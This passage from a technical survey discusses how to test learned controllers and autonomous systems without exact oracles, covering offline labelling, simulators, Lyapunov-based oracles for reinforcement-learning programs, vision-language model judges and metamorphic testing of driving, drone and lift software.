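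Testers can measure the controller's average performance from a set of starting positions, but the result depends on the positions they choose. A poor result may also mean that the task is hard or that training went badly by chance. According to Zhang's thesis, the mainstream practice is still to have human experts judge the results. The thesis proposes an automated alternative based on Lyapunov stability theory.

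### One task in many words

Vision-language-action models are learned robot controllers that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. An instruction usually specifies the goal but not the path. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, note that people can also word the same task in many ways, such as "grab the apple" or "take the apple from the table". Testers need an oracle for each instruction, and templates that generate oracles cover only the wordings someone anticipated.

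The instruction may also leave the order of the steps open. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move two independent objects and may start with either. Checking only where the objects end up avoids prescribing a path or an order, but it also accepts badly executed runs.

A model that passes a test with one wording of an instruction can fail with another. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested the model $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. It turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". In *VLCP* (2026), rewording the instructions reduced another model's success rate from 97.3% to 75.0%. The model still did fairly well on most tasks, but its success rate for picking up the butter fell from 96% to 0%.

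To count these as failures, a tester has to decide that both wordings mean the same thing. That is easy for the apple but slightly harder for the stove, since someone could reasonably think a hot plate is a separate appliance.

A model can respond consistently to reworded instructions without understanding them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that the models it tested were largely insensitive to changes in wording, and further experiments showed that they tended to ignore the instruction completely. A robot that always picks up the apple will do so however the request for the apple is worded, but it will also pick up the apple when asked for something else.

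### A learned controller with an expected output

Some learned controllers do have an exact oracle. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses among five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Engineers computed the expected cost of each advisory in advance and stored the results in five lookup tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million combinations of values for quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. The system finds the nearest entry and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

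The tables were too large for existing avionics, so *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) trained neural networks to approximate them. A tester can give such a network the inputs for any table entry and look up the expected output in the table.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five networks from a widely used set of 45 with the lookup table. The networks agreed with the table on 92% to 99% of the entries marked clear of conflict, but on only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn. An overall average could hide this difference. If nine entries in ten were clear of conflict, the first network would agree with the table on about 94% of all entries, even though it gives a different advisory on over 40% of those that call for a turn.

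These networks learned from data, as the braking controller did, but someone had already specified an answer for every table entry. The braking controller lacks an oracle because nobody has specified its correct outputs, not because it learned from data.

More than one manoeuvre can still be acceptable, even though the table prescribes only one. Where it prescribes a weak left turn, a strong left turn may also avoid the other aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports simulations in which the networks performed as well as the table, although they only approximated it. A tester who uses the table as an oracle gets an exact verdict at every entry, but will probably count some safe manoeuvres as failures.

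## Obtaining the right answer by other means

The ACAS Xu networks have an oracle because engineers had already computed an answer for every table entry. Perhaps testers can also obtain the right answer for learned components in general if they spend enough resources on it.

The best argument for this view is that an oracle works under much easier conditions than the system it checks. The braking car's detector has a tenth of a second per frame, one camera, and a computer that has to fit in a car. An oracle can take an hour on the same frame, use sensors too expensive for a production car, and use data on what happened next. It also has to handle only the tests, not every street the car will drive on.

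### Paying people

The most direct method is to pay people to label each test image and vote on the bounding boxes, as in the 2025 KITTI study. Some label errors would remain, but the main obstacle is cost.

The driverless-car company Motional released the nuScenes dataset in 2018. It covers five hours of driving and contains 1.4 million hand-labelled objects, according to Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021). At 82 seconds per object, the time for the faster KITTI procedure, labelling them would take about 32,000 hours. This estimate is rough because nuScenes has three-dimensional boxes and labellers can often copy a box from one frame to the next. Motional still considers five hours from two cities far too little to teach a car to drive anywhere, and a test set needs similar variety.

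### Labelling after the drive

Software can do much of this labelling if it works on recorded drives. Suppose the pedestrian 30 m ahead is 30 pixels high in the image. One second later, at constant speed, the car is 16 m away and the pedestrian is 56 pixels high. A labelling program that recognises him in the later frame can go back and mark him in the earlier one. The test car can also carry a laser scanner, which measures distances directly, even if the production car has only a camera.

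The robotaxi company Waymo published a method of this kind. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, start from 20-second recordings with ten laser scans a second:

1. A neural network looks for objects in each scan, with help from the four scans before it. It repeats this at ten different rotations of the scene and combines the results, which may be too slow for a moving car.
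2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object.
3. For each object, the program collects the laser points in and around its boxes from every scan in which it appears.
4. A simple classifier decides whether the object moved. If it stood still, a second network fits one box to all its points. If it moved, another network fits a box for each scan, using the scans before and after.

Qi and colleagues compared the program with people by having three experienced labellers relabel the vehicles in five recordings. They scored both against the dataset's released labels. At a required IoU of 0.7, the average precision was 86.5 for the people and 85.4 for the program. At 0.8, it was 60.5 for the people and 56.9 for the program. *DetZero* (2023) reports a later method that beat the human score by 3.8 points at the 0.7 threshold. However, it also reports that the people relabelled from single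 scans and that the released labels were based on several, so people given several scans might have done better.

Waymo (2021) describes its automatic labels as at least as good as experts' labels, and used them to annotate a public dataset of road users' movements. The evidence is weaker for pedestrians, because the comparison with human labellers covered only vehicles. Using the whole recording instead of five scans raised the average precision for vehicles from 79.7 to 84.5, but for pedestrians only from 81.8 to 82.9 (at an IoU threshold of 0.5). The program also missed some people who were sitting or mostly hidden. *DetZero* produced fewer pedestrian labels than human labellers did, particularly for hard, distant cases. An oracle built this way would probably accept a car braking system's detector even if it missed distant pedestrians.

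Motional already looks for disagreements between its on-car detector and an offline one. In one of its examples, a tree hides a pedestrian from the car. The offline system detected him before and after, so it infers that he was there in between. This label is right, but it is unclear whether the on-car detector made a mistake, since the tree blocked its sensors at that moment. A tester who counts the frame as a miss blames the detector for not reporting a pedestrian the car could have known about only from its memory of earlier frames.

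### Simulators

A tester who places a pedestrian in a simulated scene already knows where the pedestrian is. The simulator used for robot arms in *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) takes the position, rotation and model of every object as input before it draws the scene. With the same information, a driving simulator can calculate the exact box around the pedestrian in each frame and the exact gap between the pedestrian and the car, so nobody has to label the simulated driving by hand.

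The tester still has to decide which pedestrians the component should detect, since the simulator also gives an exact position for someone 300 m away who is only three pixels high in the image.

The images are also artificial. Waymo (2026) presents a generative model that produces realistic camera and laser data and can continue a real event with generated images. This probably makes the scenes more convincing but the labels less certain, since the model could add a pedestrian that nobody placed in the scene. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own paired tests of how similarly a robotaxi drives in simulation and on the road. Similar driving is good evidence about the vehicle as a whole, but a detector could still make different mistakes on simulated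 pedestrians than on real ones.

Even when a simulator records exact positions, repeating a test can change the verdict. In *Automated Test Oracles for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues (2025) ran 200 random driving tests ten times each. On a town map, 79% of the tests gave mixed verdicts on whether the car left its lane, compared with 1.5% on a map with a single road. A tester may therefore need many runs to judge one test.

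For controllers, knowing where everything is does not determine what the car should have done. Waymo (2026) provides a partial substitute with a model of how a competent human responds to a conflict on the road, which Waymo can apply to virtual versions of real crashes. The model gives the tester a standard for collision avoidance, but not a unique correct action.

### Test problems with a known answer

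A tester who can't work out the answer to the real problem can use one whose answer is known. Zhang does this for reinforcement-learning programs, in work first published at ICSE 2025, a software engineering conference. The test problems come from control theory, and the oracle judges the program that trains controllers.

Let $X(t)$ be the state of a system at time $t$, written as a list of numbers that are all zero once the system has settled. In a linear system, the next state is

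$$X(t+1) = A X(t) + B U(t),$$

where $U(t)$ is the controller's action and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. If the controller is also linear, with $U(t) = -K X(t)$, then $X(t+1) = \tilde{A} X(t)$ with $\tilde{A} = A - BK$. Now take a positive-definite symmetric matrix $Q$, such as the identity matrix, and solve

$$\tilde{A}^T P \tilde{A} - P + Q = 0$$

for $P$. If $P$ is also symmetric and positive definite, the system is stable, and $V(X) = X^T P X$ is a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the settled state, positive everywhere else, and falls at each step because

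$$V(X(t+1)) - V(X(t)) = X(t)^T(\tilde{A}^T P \tilde{A} - P)X(t) = -X(t)^T Q X(t) < 0.$$

As an example with a single state variable, let $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)$ and let the controller be $u = -0.7x$, so the state halves at each step. With $Q = 1$, the equation becomes $0.25P - P + 1 = 0$, so $P = 4/3$. Starting from $x = 3$, $V$ falls from 12 to 3 and then to 0.75. A weaker controller, $u = -0.1x$, would move the state from 3 to 3.3 and raise $V$ from 12 to 14.5.

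The oracle works as follows:

1. It generates 20 stable linear systems at random and computes $V$ for each.
2. It has the training program learn a controller for each system, with the reward $e^{-V(X)} + \alpha e^{-\lVert X \rVert}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The reward is highest at the settled state. The program is not given the rule that $V$ must fall.
3. It starts each trained controller from 800 random states, lets it act once, and counts how often $V$ falls.
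4. A controller passes if $V$ falls for at least a share $\vartheta$ of these states. The oracle calls the training program faulty if fewer than a share $\theta$ of the 20 controllers pass.

A good controller certainly exists for each system, because the oracle built the system around one. Zhang acknowledges it is a conjecture that correct training software will find a similar one.

The benchmark contains 112 versions of three training programs, A2C, PPO and TD3, from the Stable Baselines3 library. Half are faulty, 53 with artificial bugs and three with real bugs from the library's history. The other 56 are the three original programs and copies of them with harmless instructions added. The false-alarm figures therefore come from only three distinct programs.

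Three people with computing degrees served as the human judges. They looked at 672 recordings of trained controllers doing two standard exercises, six recordings for each program. A program counted as faulty if any of its recordings looked abnormal. The table gives the human result and four of the 15 settings of the oracle:

| Judge | Faulty programs flagged (of 56) | Correct programs flagged (of 56) | Accuracy |
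|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, $\vartheta$ = 100%, $\theta$ = 75% | 45 | 15 | 76.8% |
| Oracle, $\vartheta$ = 97.5%, $\theta$ = 75% | 36 | 2 | 80.4% |
| Oracle, $\vartheta$ = 95%, $\theta$ = 75% | 34 | 0 | 80.4% |
| Oracle, $\vartheta$ = 90%, $\theta$ = 25% | 20 | 0 | 67.9% |
| Human judges | 38 | 38 | 50.0% |

The human judges did no better than guessing, but they were not a very demanding baseline. They reported about six hours of work in total, or 32 seconds per recording. Their mistakes also compound, because a program is flagged if any one of its six recordings is judged abnormal. If a judge wrongly rejects 17% of normal recordings, independently of one another, then $1 - 0.83^6$, or about 67%, of correct programs are flagged.

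Zhang highlights the first setting in the table, which finds the most bugs. At this setting, however, the oracle flagged all 30 versions of TD3, both correct and faulty, so it provided no information about that program. For A2C and PPO, it raised no false alarms and found 30 of 41 faulty versions. The setting with $\vartheta$ = 95% and $\theta$ = 75% looks better for practical use, since it found 34 faults with no false alarms. But this choice was made after seeing the results, so it would need confirmation on other programs.

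The oracle was cheaper than human judges. The whole comparison took 129 hours on a laptop, which Zhang prices at about $8, against $61 for the judges. Designing such an oracle is harder than running it. An earlier version in the same thesis, which used fuzzy logic to build rewards for chosen behaviours, did not significantly beat human judges on most measures.

Because the known answer is for the test problem rather than the application, the oracle could expose a bug in the program that trained the braking controller, but it cannot show whether that controller brakes in time.

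### Predicting normal behaviour

Another way to get an expected output is to learn it from earlier runs. Zhang compares two such oracles on ArduCopter, an autopilot for multirotor drones. Both predict the drone's next position from its recent ones and label a run as faulty if the prediction errors contain an outlier.

The older method, system identification, fits a mathematical model to the drone's motion during the run. It assumes that bugs make the path jitter, and it needs no previous flights. The newer method uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, trained on 3,000 simulated flights of a released version of ArduCopter.

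The test covered 37 faulty versions of the autopilot, with 10,000 simulated runs of each. The transformer missed fewer faults, and system identification raised fewer false alarms. For versions with a single bug, both differences were large (about 0.9 standard deviations) and statistically significant. For versions with three bugs, the difference in false alarms was not quite significant.

Both oracles detect unusual behaviour, which isn't always wrong. The transformer relies on the earlier version having been well debugged. If a new release makes the car brake half a second earlier, a transformer trained on the old release may flag the improvement as a fault. System identification can instead miss a real fault, since a car that drives smoothly into a pedestrian produces no jitter beforehand.

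### Predicting the verdict from the test input

Jodat and colleagues predict whether a test will fail without running it. Their oracle consists of assertions about the test input. One of their examples is that a car travelling at 100 km/h or more on a road that turns by more than 64° will leave its lane. If no assertion applies, the verdict is inconclusive and the tester has to run the simulator.

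To learn the assertions, they run 200 tests (100 for their slowest system) and label each as passed or failed according to the requirements. Genetic programming, a search method, then starts with random conditions on the inputs and repeatedly changes and recombines the ones that best separate failed tests from passed ones. The most accurate version scores conditions with the Ochiai formula, which programmers use to find lines of code likely to be faulty. Each assertion predicts a verdict for tests that meet its condition, and its confidence is the share of those labelled tests for which the prediction is correct. The tester sets a minimum confidence and discards assertions below it.

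Raising this minimum makes the verdicts more accurate but reduces their number. For a network router whose tests take about 4.5 minutes each, an oracle with a minimum of 0.6 to 0.7 gave a verdict on about 80% of tests, and 78% of those verdicts were right. With a minimum of at least 0.9, the oracle for one driving requirement (keeping a safe distance from static objects) gave verdicts on only 24% of tests, but all of those verdicts were right.

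The kinds of error also depend on the learning method. At minimums below 0.9, genetic programming with Ochiai generally missed the fewest faults, while a standard method that learns if-then rules raised the fewest false alarms. The results would probably be somewhat worse in ordinary use, because Jodat and colleagues kept only tests whose verdicts were the same in all ten runs, or in at least eight of ten for the most erratic systems.

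Some of the learned assertions revealed problems with the tests. For an aircraft autopilot, about 47% of the assertions that predicted failure pointed to missing assumptions about the inputs, such as the assumption that a certain pitch wheel setting should not occur during a climb. Engineers can use these assertions to exclude invalid tests.

I would not call this a full oracle, however, because an assertion depends only on the input and so gives the same verdict on a test before and after someone introduces a bug. It can save simulator time while engineers explore one version of a system, but they cannot use it to check whether the next version is worse. Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, renames these oracles "test validators", which seems a better description.

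### A model that watches the robot

General-purpose models may need no training for the particular system. Saurabh and colleagues use a vision-language model, which accepts images and text. They give it the frames of a video and the robot's instruction, and ask whether the robot succeeded. In a second prompt, they ask for a quality grade of high, medium or low, using rules originally written for human graders.

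The test used 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms doing four tasks. Existing labels marked half of the videos as successes and half as failures. The judges were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four open-source models were dropped after a pilot study because they classified every video as a success.

The results come as precision $p$ (the share of videos judged successful that really were) and recall $r$ (the share of real successes that the model recognised). Because successes and failures are equally common here, the share of failures that the judge accepts is $r(1-p)/p$, and the share of successes that it rejects is $1-r$. This gives the following approximate error rates:

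| Task | GPT-4.1: missed faults | GPT-4.1: false alarms | Gemini 2.5 Flash: missed faults | Gemini 2.5 Flash: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Put an object in a container | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |
| Put an object on another | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |

GPT-4.1 was strict and rejected many good runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was usually lenient and accepted many bad ones. The missed faults were typically runs in which the arm almost finished, or put a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can. Quality was harder to judge. The better model chose the correct grade at most 48% of the time, and both often missed hesitation, vibration or a brief loss of grip. Both models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so newer judges may do considerably better.

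Each verdict costs about $0.03 and takes 7 seconds. Saurabh and colleagues still consider people faster and more reliable for a few videos, but a model can judge thousands in parallel. The approach would be most useful for real robots, where nobody has a record of every object's position. All the test videos came from a simulator, though, where a program can check the final positions directly, as the oracles in *MANGO* do.

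### Checking the judge

The main objection to these learned judges is that they have their own oracle problem. A tester who doesn't know whether the robot succeeded doesn't know whether the judge is right either. This applies to offline labelling too, since its networks learned from human labels.

Defenders of learned judges can reply that the tester needs the right answer only for a sample. Suppose people label enough videos to establish that a judge misses a share $m$ of failures and rejects a share $a$ of successes. If it rejects a share $q$ of a new batch, the true failure rate $f$ satisfies

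$$q = f(1-m) + (1-f)a, \quad \text{so} \quad f = \frac{q-a}{1-m-a}.$$

For GPT-4.1 on the last task in the table, $m$ is about 0.03 and $a$ about 0.25, so if the model rejects 40% of a batch, the true failure rate is only about 20%. Calibration makes even a rather inaccurate judge useful for estimating how often a robot fails, but it doesn't show which rejected runs were failures.

This works less well with a poor judge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the first task, the denominator is only 0.16, so an error of 3 points in $q$ changes the estimated failure rate by 19 points. The sample also has to resemble the new batch. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 18% of failures on one task and 57% on another, so a tester who calibrated it on the former would badly overestimate the share of failures it catches on the latter.

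The sample may also need to be large. Under the bound that Pai uses for test images, 200 independent labelled runs are enough to estimate an error rate to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, but estimating it to within one point takes about 18,400.

The other reply is that a judge can report its uncertainty, so that people check only the doubtful verdicts. This did not work well in *VISOR*. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its success-or-failure verdicts an average probability of over 99.9%, even on the tasks where it accepted more than half of the failures. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error never exceeded about 0.31 for either model and was close to zero for GPT-4.1 on the first task.

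Jodat and colleagues' confidence levels were more useful, probably because they come from labelled runs rather than the judge's own estimate. With a required confidence of at least 0.9, the oracle wrongly accepted failures in less than 3% of all tests, though it also reached a verdict on fewer tests. But this calibration depends on the quality of the labels, which need to come from outside the system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driver, a simulator and a "critic" that evaluates the driving, all based on the same foundation model. Labels from a related model could contain the same mistakes as the critic, so a tester would need people or independent sensors to find out how often the critic is wrong.

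## Checking relations between runs

In metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, a tester runs the system twice and checks whether the two outputs are consistent. The tester needs neither the right answer nor a trustworthy judge.

A sine routine like the one in Weyuker's example can be tested with the identity $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, which means that sin 42° must equal sin 138°. If the routine adds up only the first three terms of the usual series, $x - x^3/6 + x^5/120$, it returns 0.6692 for 42°, which is almost right, but 0.7553 for 138°. Because the two results differ so much, the tester knows that the routine is faulty without looking up either sine.

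The first run is called the source test, and the second is called the follow-up test. The tester creates the follow-up input by changing the source input in a known way. The metamorphic relation is the condition that should hold between the two outputs.

A violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. The relation can also hold when both outputs are wrong. For example, a routine that returned 0.7 for every angle would always satisfy it. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, such an oracle is complete (provided the relation follows from what the program should compute) but not sound.

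A relation can involve more than two runs, and it can be an inequality. Liu, Luu and colleagues, in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a program $g$ that finds the shortest distance between two points in a network. With 12 points that all connect to one another, there are almost ten million possible routes from A to B, so checking the answer directly is tedious. But a detour through a third point C can't be shorter than the shortest route:

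$$g(A,C) + g(C,B) \ge g(A,B).$$

If the program reports shortest distances of 7 km from A to C, 4 km from C to B and 12 km from A to B, it is faulty, because the route through C is only 11 km.

### Same output or predictable change

The relation $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ requires the same output from both runs, whereas $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$ requires the output to change in a known way. The braking car's detector has relations of both kinds:

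- **Same output.** Darken a camera frame slightly, as if a cloud had passed over. The detector should report the same pedestrian in the same place.
- **Predictable change.** Cut 50 pixels off the left edge of the frame. The pedestrian's box should keep its size and move 50 pixels to the left, for example from pixel 420 to pixel 370.

A detector that ignored the image and always reported a pedestrian in the same place would satisfy the first relation but violate the second, so testers need both kinds.

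For the braking itself, a tester can often predict only the direction of the change. If the pedestrian stands 25 m ahead instead of 30 m, the car should stop no farther along the road. Suppose it stops after 20 m when the pedestrian is at 30 m, and after 23 m when the pedestrian is at 25 m. Each run looks fine separately because the car never reaches the pedestrian, but together they violate the relation. Such relations suit learned controllers because they don't specify when the car should brake.

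### Obstacles that disappeared from Baidu Apollo

Liu and colleagues cite an early test by Zhou and Sun as evidence of the method's promise. In 2018, Zhou and Sun tested how Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, finds obstacles with LiDAR, a laser scanner that represents the surroundings as a cloud of points. They published the results in 2019.

Apollo first uses a map to remove points outside the region of interest, which covers the road and junctions. A neural network then looks for obstacles among the remaining points, and another step draws boxes around them. Extra points outside the region should therefore not hide anything on the road. If $O$ is the set of obstacles found in the original frame and $O'$ the set found after adding the points, the relation is

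$$O \subseteq O'.$$

The test had three steps:

1. Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 frames at random from a recording that Baidu's engineers had made in September 2017, and ran Apollo's obstacle detection on each.
2. They scattered $n$ random points outside the region of interest, at heights between the lowest and highest points in the frame.
3. They ran the detection again and compared the results.

The experiment used three values of $n$, with 1,000 pairs of runs for each. A frame normally contains more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was less than 1% of the data.

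| Points added | Pairs with fewer obstacles after the change | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one frame, three cars disappeared after the addition of 1,000 points. In another, a pedestrian disappeared after the addition of only 10.

To check the relation exactly, a program has to work out which obstacle in $O'$ corresponds to which in $O$. Zhou and Sun found it easier to count the obstacles. If $O \subseteq O'$, then $|O| \le |O'|$, so a lower count proves that something has gone missing. However, if the pedestrian disappears and a false car appears elsewhere, the count stays the same and the test passes. The rates in the table are therefore lower bounds.

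Random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, because the rate rises steeply with the number of points. Running each unchanged frame twice would still have been a useful control. The test also left out the step that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, so the vehicle might still have kept track of an obstacle that was missing from one frame.

Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Baidu's team replied on 19 March, confirming the error with the words "It might happen" and suggesting further training on altered data. Zhou and Sun had no access to Uber's software, so their result doesn't explain the crash. It is also weak evidence about later versions of Apollo.

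### Steering in rain and fog

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, a tool for testing neural networks that steer a car from camera images. They tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had done well in a competition run by the online school Udacity. DeepTest changes the brightness or contrast of an image, blurs, shifts or rotates it, or adds rain or fog. The steering angle should then stay roughly the same.

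The difficulty is the word "roughly". A car can safely steer at slightly different angles, so requiring identical outputs would raise many false alarms. Tian and colleagues instead used the network's ordinary error as a yardstick. Let $\hat\theta_i$ be the angle at which a human driver steered in image $i$, and $\theta_{ti}$ the network's angle for the changed image. The test passes if

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \text{MSE}_{orig},$$

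where $\text{MSE}_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images and $\lambda$ sets the tolerance.

This formula compares the follow-up output with a human label, not with the source output, so this form of the method still needs labels, although it reuses one label for many versions of an image. The formula can also allow very large deviations. Chauffeur's reported mean squared error is 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. With $\lambda = 5$, the permitted deviation is $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$, or almost 14 degrees.

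At that setting DeepTest reported 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from combinations of changes and 330 from single simple changes. Tian and colleagues checked them by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms. One network, Rambo, made 4,112 of the errors in fog, about 65% of the total, so DeepTest mainly found that one network could not handle artificial fog, along with a smaller number of other problems.

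DeepTest also searched for its own combinations of changes, keeping those that activated parts of the network that earlier images had not. In one part of Chauffeur, 100 original images activated 46% of the neurons, and the search raised this to 88%. After Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with some of the altered images, its mean squared error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10.

Liu and colleagues later tested Chauffeur, Rambo and a third network, Autumn, with 75 new relations. Many of these compare two changed images with each other, such as light rain with heavy rain, whereas an older relation might compare a dry scene with a rainy one. By their measure, Rambo responded badly in 35.3% of cases when light rain became medium and in 51.5% when it became heavy, compared with 10.3% and 15.1% for Autumn. Testing several levels of rain helps engineers find the level at which a network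 starts to fail.

### Relations on how well a system performs

Metamorphic relations can also apply to performance measures, which is useful when a system has many acceptable ways to do its job. In *QoS-aware Metamorphic Testing*, Ayerdi, Segura and colleagues applied this idea to the program that decides which lift answers which call in lifts made by Orona. The program follows written rules and has no learned component, but it has the same oracle problem because nobody can easily say what the average waiting time should be for a given building and set of passengers.

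One relation concerns the total number of lift movements. If the tester adds one call to a list of calls, a lift needs at most two more movements, one to reach the passenger and one to reach the destination. If $TM_s$ is the number of movements in the source test and $TM_f$ the number in the follow-up test, then

$$TM_s \le TM_f \le TM_s + 2.$$

A test that took 9 movements should take between 9 and 11 with the extra call. If it takes 13, the verdict is −2 because it exceeds the upper limit by 2. Engineers can use these verdicts to look at the worst violations first.

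A similar relation limits the total distance. In a building with 10 floors, a call from floor 3 to floor 8 adds at most 12 floors of travel, because at worst the lift comes down 7 floors from the top and then goes up 5.

These limits describe trends and have exceptions, especially in short tests. Ayerdi and colleagues therefore allow a follow-up value of up to $a$ times the expected limit plus $b$, and choose $a$ and $b$ with the help of lift experts so that the current production version passes. A fault already in the production version could then go unnoticed. The relations did detect faults that the researchers planted in copies of the program, and Orona can reuse the relations for each new release, which spreads out the experts' effort.

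In *Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Valle applied the approach to a simulated self-driving car, using measures of driving quality instead of waiting times. For the braking car, a tester could require that approaching the same pedestrian more slowly never leads to harsher braking.

### Checking relations on the road

Since a relation needs no expected output, a vehicle can also check it while driving. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) does this for lane-keeping cars. Its monitor changes each camera image and gives the changed image to the same neural network, but the network's output for the changed image is not used for steering.

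Four of the five relations require the same output after the monitor darkens the image slightly, raises its contrast, adds noise or blurs it. The fifth requires a predictable change. If the monitor mirrors the image, the steering angle should change sign. For this relation the monitor calculates

$$u = |-s - s_f|,$$

where $s$ is the steering angle for the original image and $s_f$ the angle for the mirrored one. If the network steers at 0.30 for the original and −0.10 for the mirror image, $u$ is 0.20. A high value suggests that the network is unreliable in this situation, and the car can then slow down or hand over to a driver. To avoid alarms over a single odd frame, the monitor combines values from several recent frames. It raises an alarm above a threshold based on the highest value in the training data.

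The tests used a small rover that followed coloured tape at up to 0.4 m/s, and a car in Udacity's simulator. Some failures had external causes, such as fog or an obstacle. Others were internal and came from networks that the researchers had deliberately trained badly, for instance with wrong steering angles for 15% or 20% of the images. At best, the monitor detected 65% of external and 100% of internal problems on the rover, and 54% and 88% in the simulator. An engineer who has to choose a relation in advance may get lower detection rates.

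The high figures for badly trained networks make sense because a metamorphic monitor uses the network's own outputs. SelfOracle, an older monitor, checks only whether the camera image resembles the training images, so it is unlikely to detect a bad network on an ordinary road. The mirror relation assumes a camera in the middle of the car, and it would not work for overtaking, which drivers usually do on one side only.

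### Generated weather

Early tools added rain and fog with ordinary photo-editing filters. DeepRoad (2018) generated the weather with a neural network, and newer work uses popular image-generation models. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) used Stable Diffusion XL to slightly alter the background, add snow, or narrow the lane in images from Udacity's simulator. The lane's direction stayed the same, so the driving network's output should have changed by no more than a set tolerance.

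The snow relation did best, with violations preceding 141 of 196 crashes (72%). DeepRoad predicted 22% of crashes, and one of the best versions of SelfOracle predicted 55%.

The snow relation did worse on false alarms, raising one in 15% of normal cases, against about 6% for each of the other two. Zhang and colleagues still report the highest precision for it, 66%, against 37% for that version of SelfOracle, but they tested their relation on only 480 normal cases and SelfOracle on 3,142. With 3,142 normal cases, the snow relation would have raised about 471 false alarms at the same rate, and its precision would have fallen to about 23%. The generated snow seems to reveal more weaknesses but also to cause more false alarms. Some of those may come from the images themselves, since a generator can change more than the tester intended.

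### The case for relations

Advocates of metamorphic testing point first to the cost of labels. Zhou and Sun made 3,000 pairs of tests without anyone marking a single obstacle. With five relations, a computer can turn an hour of the braking car's frames into 180,000 pairs, whereas labelling those frames by hand would take hundreds of hours. (Neighbouring frames are so similar that many of the pairs would be near-duplicates, but the computer's time is cheap.)

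The second argument is that testers can use a relation to generate tests as well as to judge the results. The relation defines both how to change an input and what the output should then be, so testers can turn one recorded drive on a sunny day into tests for rain, snow and darkness.

Testers can also reuse a relation on other systems and on later versions of the same one. The darkening relation applies to any camera-based detector, whatever network is inside, and still applies after retraining. Testers have used the method on drones, lifts and driving software, and Valle and colleagues have applied it to robots that follow written instructions.

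### Finding the relations

The usual objection is that someone has to think of the relations first. Segura, Alonso and colleagues (2022), who favour the method, describe this as mostly manual and creative work. A single relation such as "a darker image should give the same result" is easy to think of, but finding thirty that reveal different faults is much harder.

One way to find relations is to start from a pattern, a general relation that gives rise to many specific ones. Symmetry is a common pattern, since many systems should behave the same when seen from another viewpoint. Zhou and Sun describe how researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland applied it to a simulated drone by rotating all the objects around it. In some orientations the drone had trouble landing. The researchers had not rotated the sun, so a shadow fell on the landing pad and disrupted the drone's vision system. The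 test revealed this weakness even though it did not make quite the change they intended.

In the lift study, one pattern, "add a call", produced separate relations for movements, distance and waiting time. Ayerdi, Valle and colleagues later developed a pattern for relations on performance in general in *Performance-Driven Metamorphic Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). In *Validating Autonomous Driving* (2025), Yifan Zhang used patterns to test driving simulators and found defects in CARLA, which many researchers use, and in a simulator made by the carmaker NIO. Testers who rely on a simulator for correct answers can therefore use relations to find errors in the simulator itself.

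The thesis also allows relations that are only guesses. If the system violates one, the guess may be wrong, in which case the tester has learned something about how the system works.

Another answer is to let a computer find the relations. For websites that people search, such as IMDb or YouTube, Segura and colleagues generate hundreds of relations in seconds from a short description of the search options. Physical systems have no such simple description, but two other methods have shown some success:

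- **Genetic programming**, which Jodat and colleagues used to learn assertions, can also search for relations. *GAssertMRs* is a tool of this kind for lifts, and according to *Generating metamorphic relations for cyber-physical systems with genetic programming* (2021), its relations did better in most cases than those made with the help of experts. Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming*, start instead from the assumptions that engineers made when they designed a controller, and use genetic programming to combine the resulting relations into new tests.
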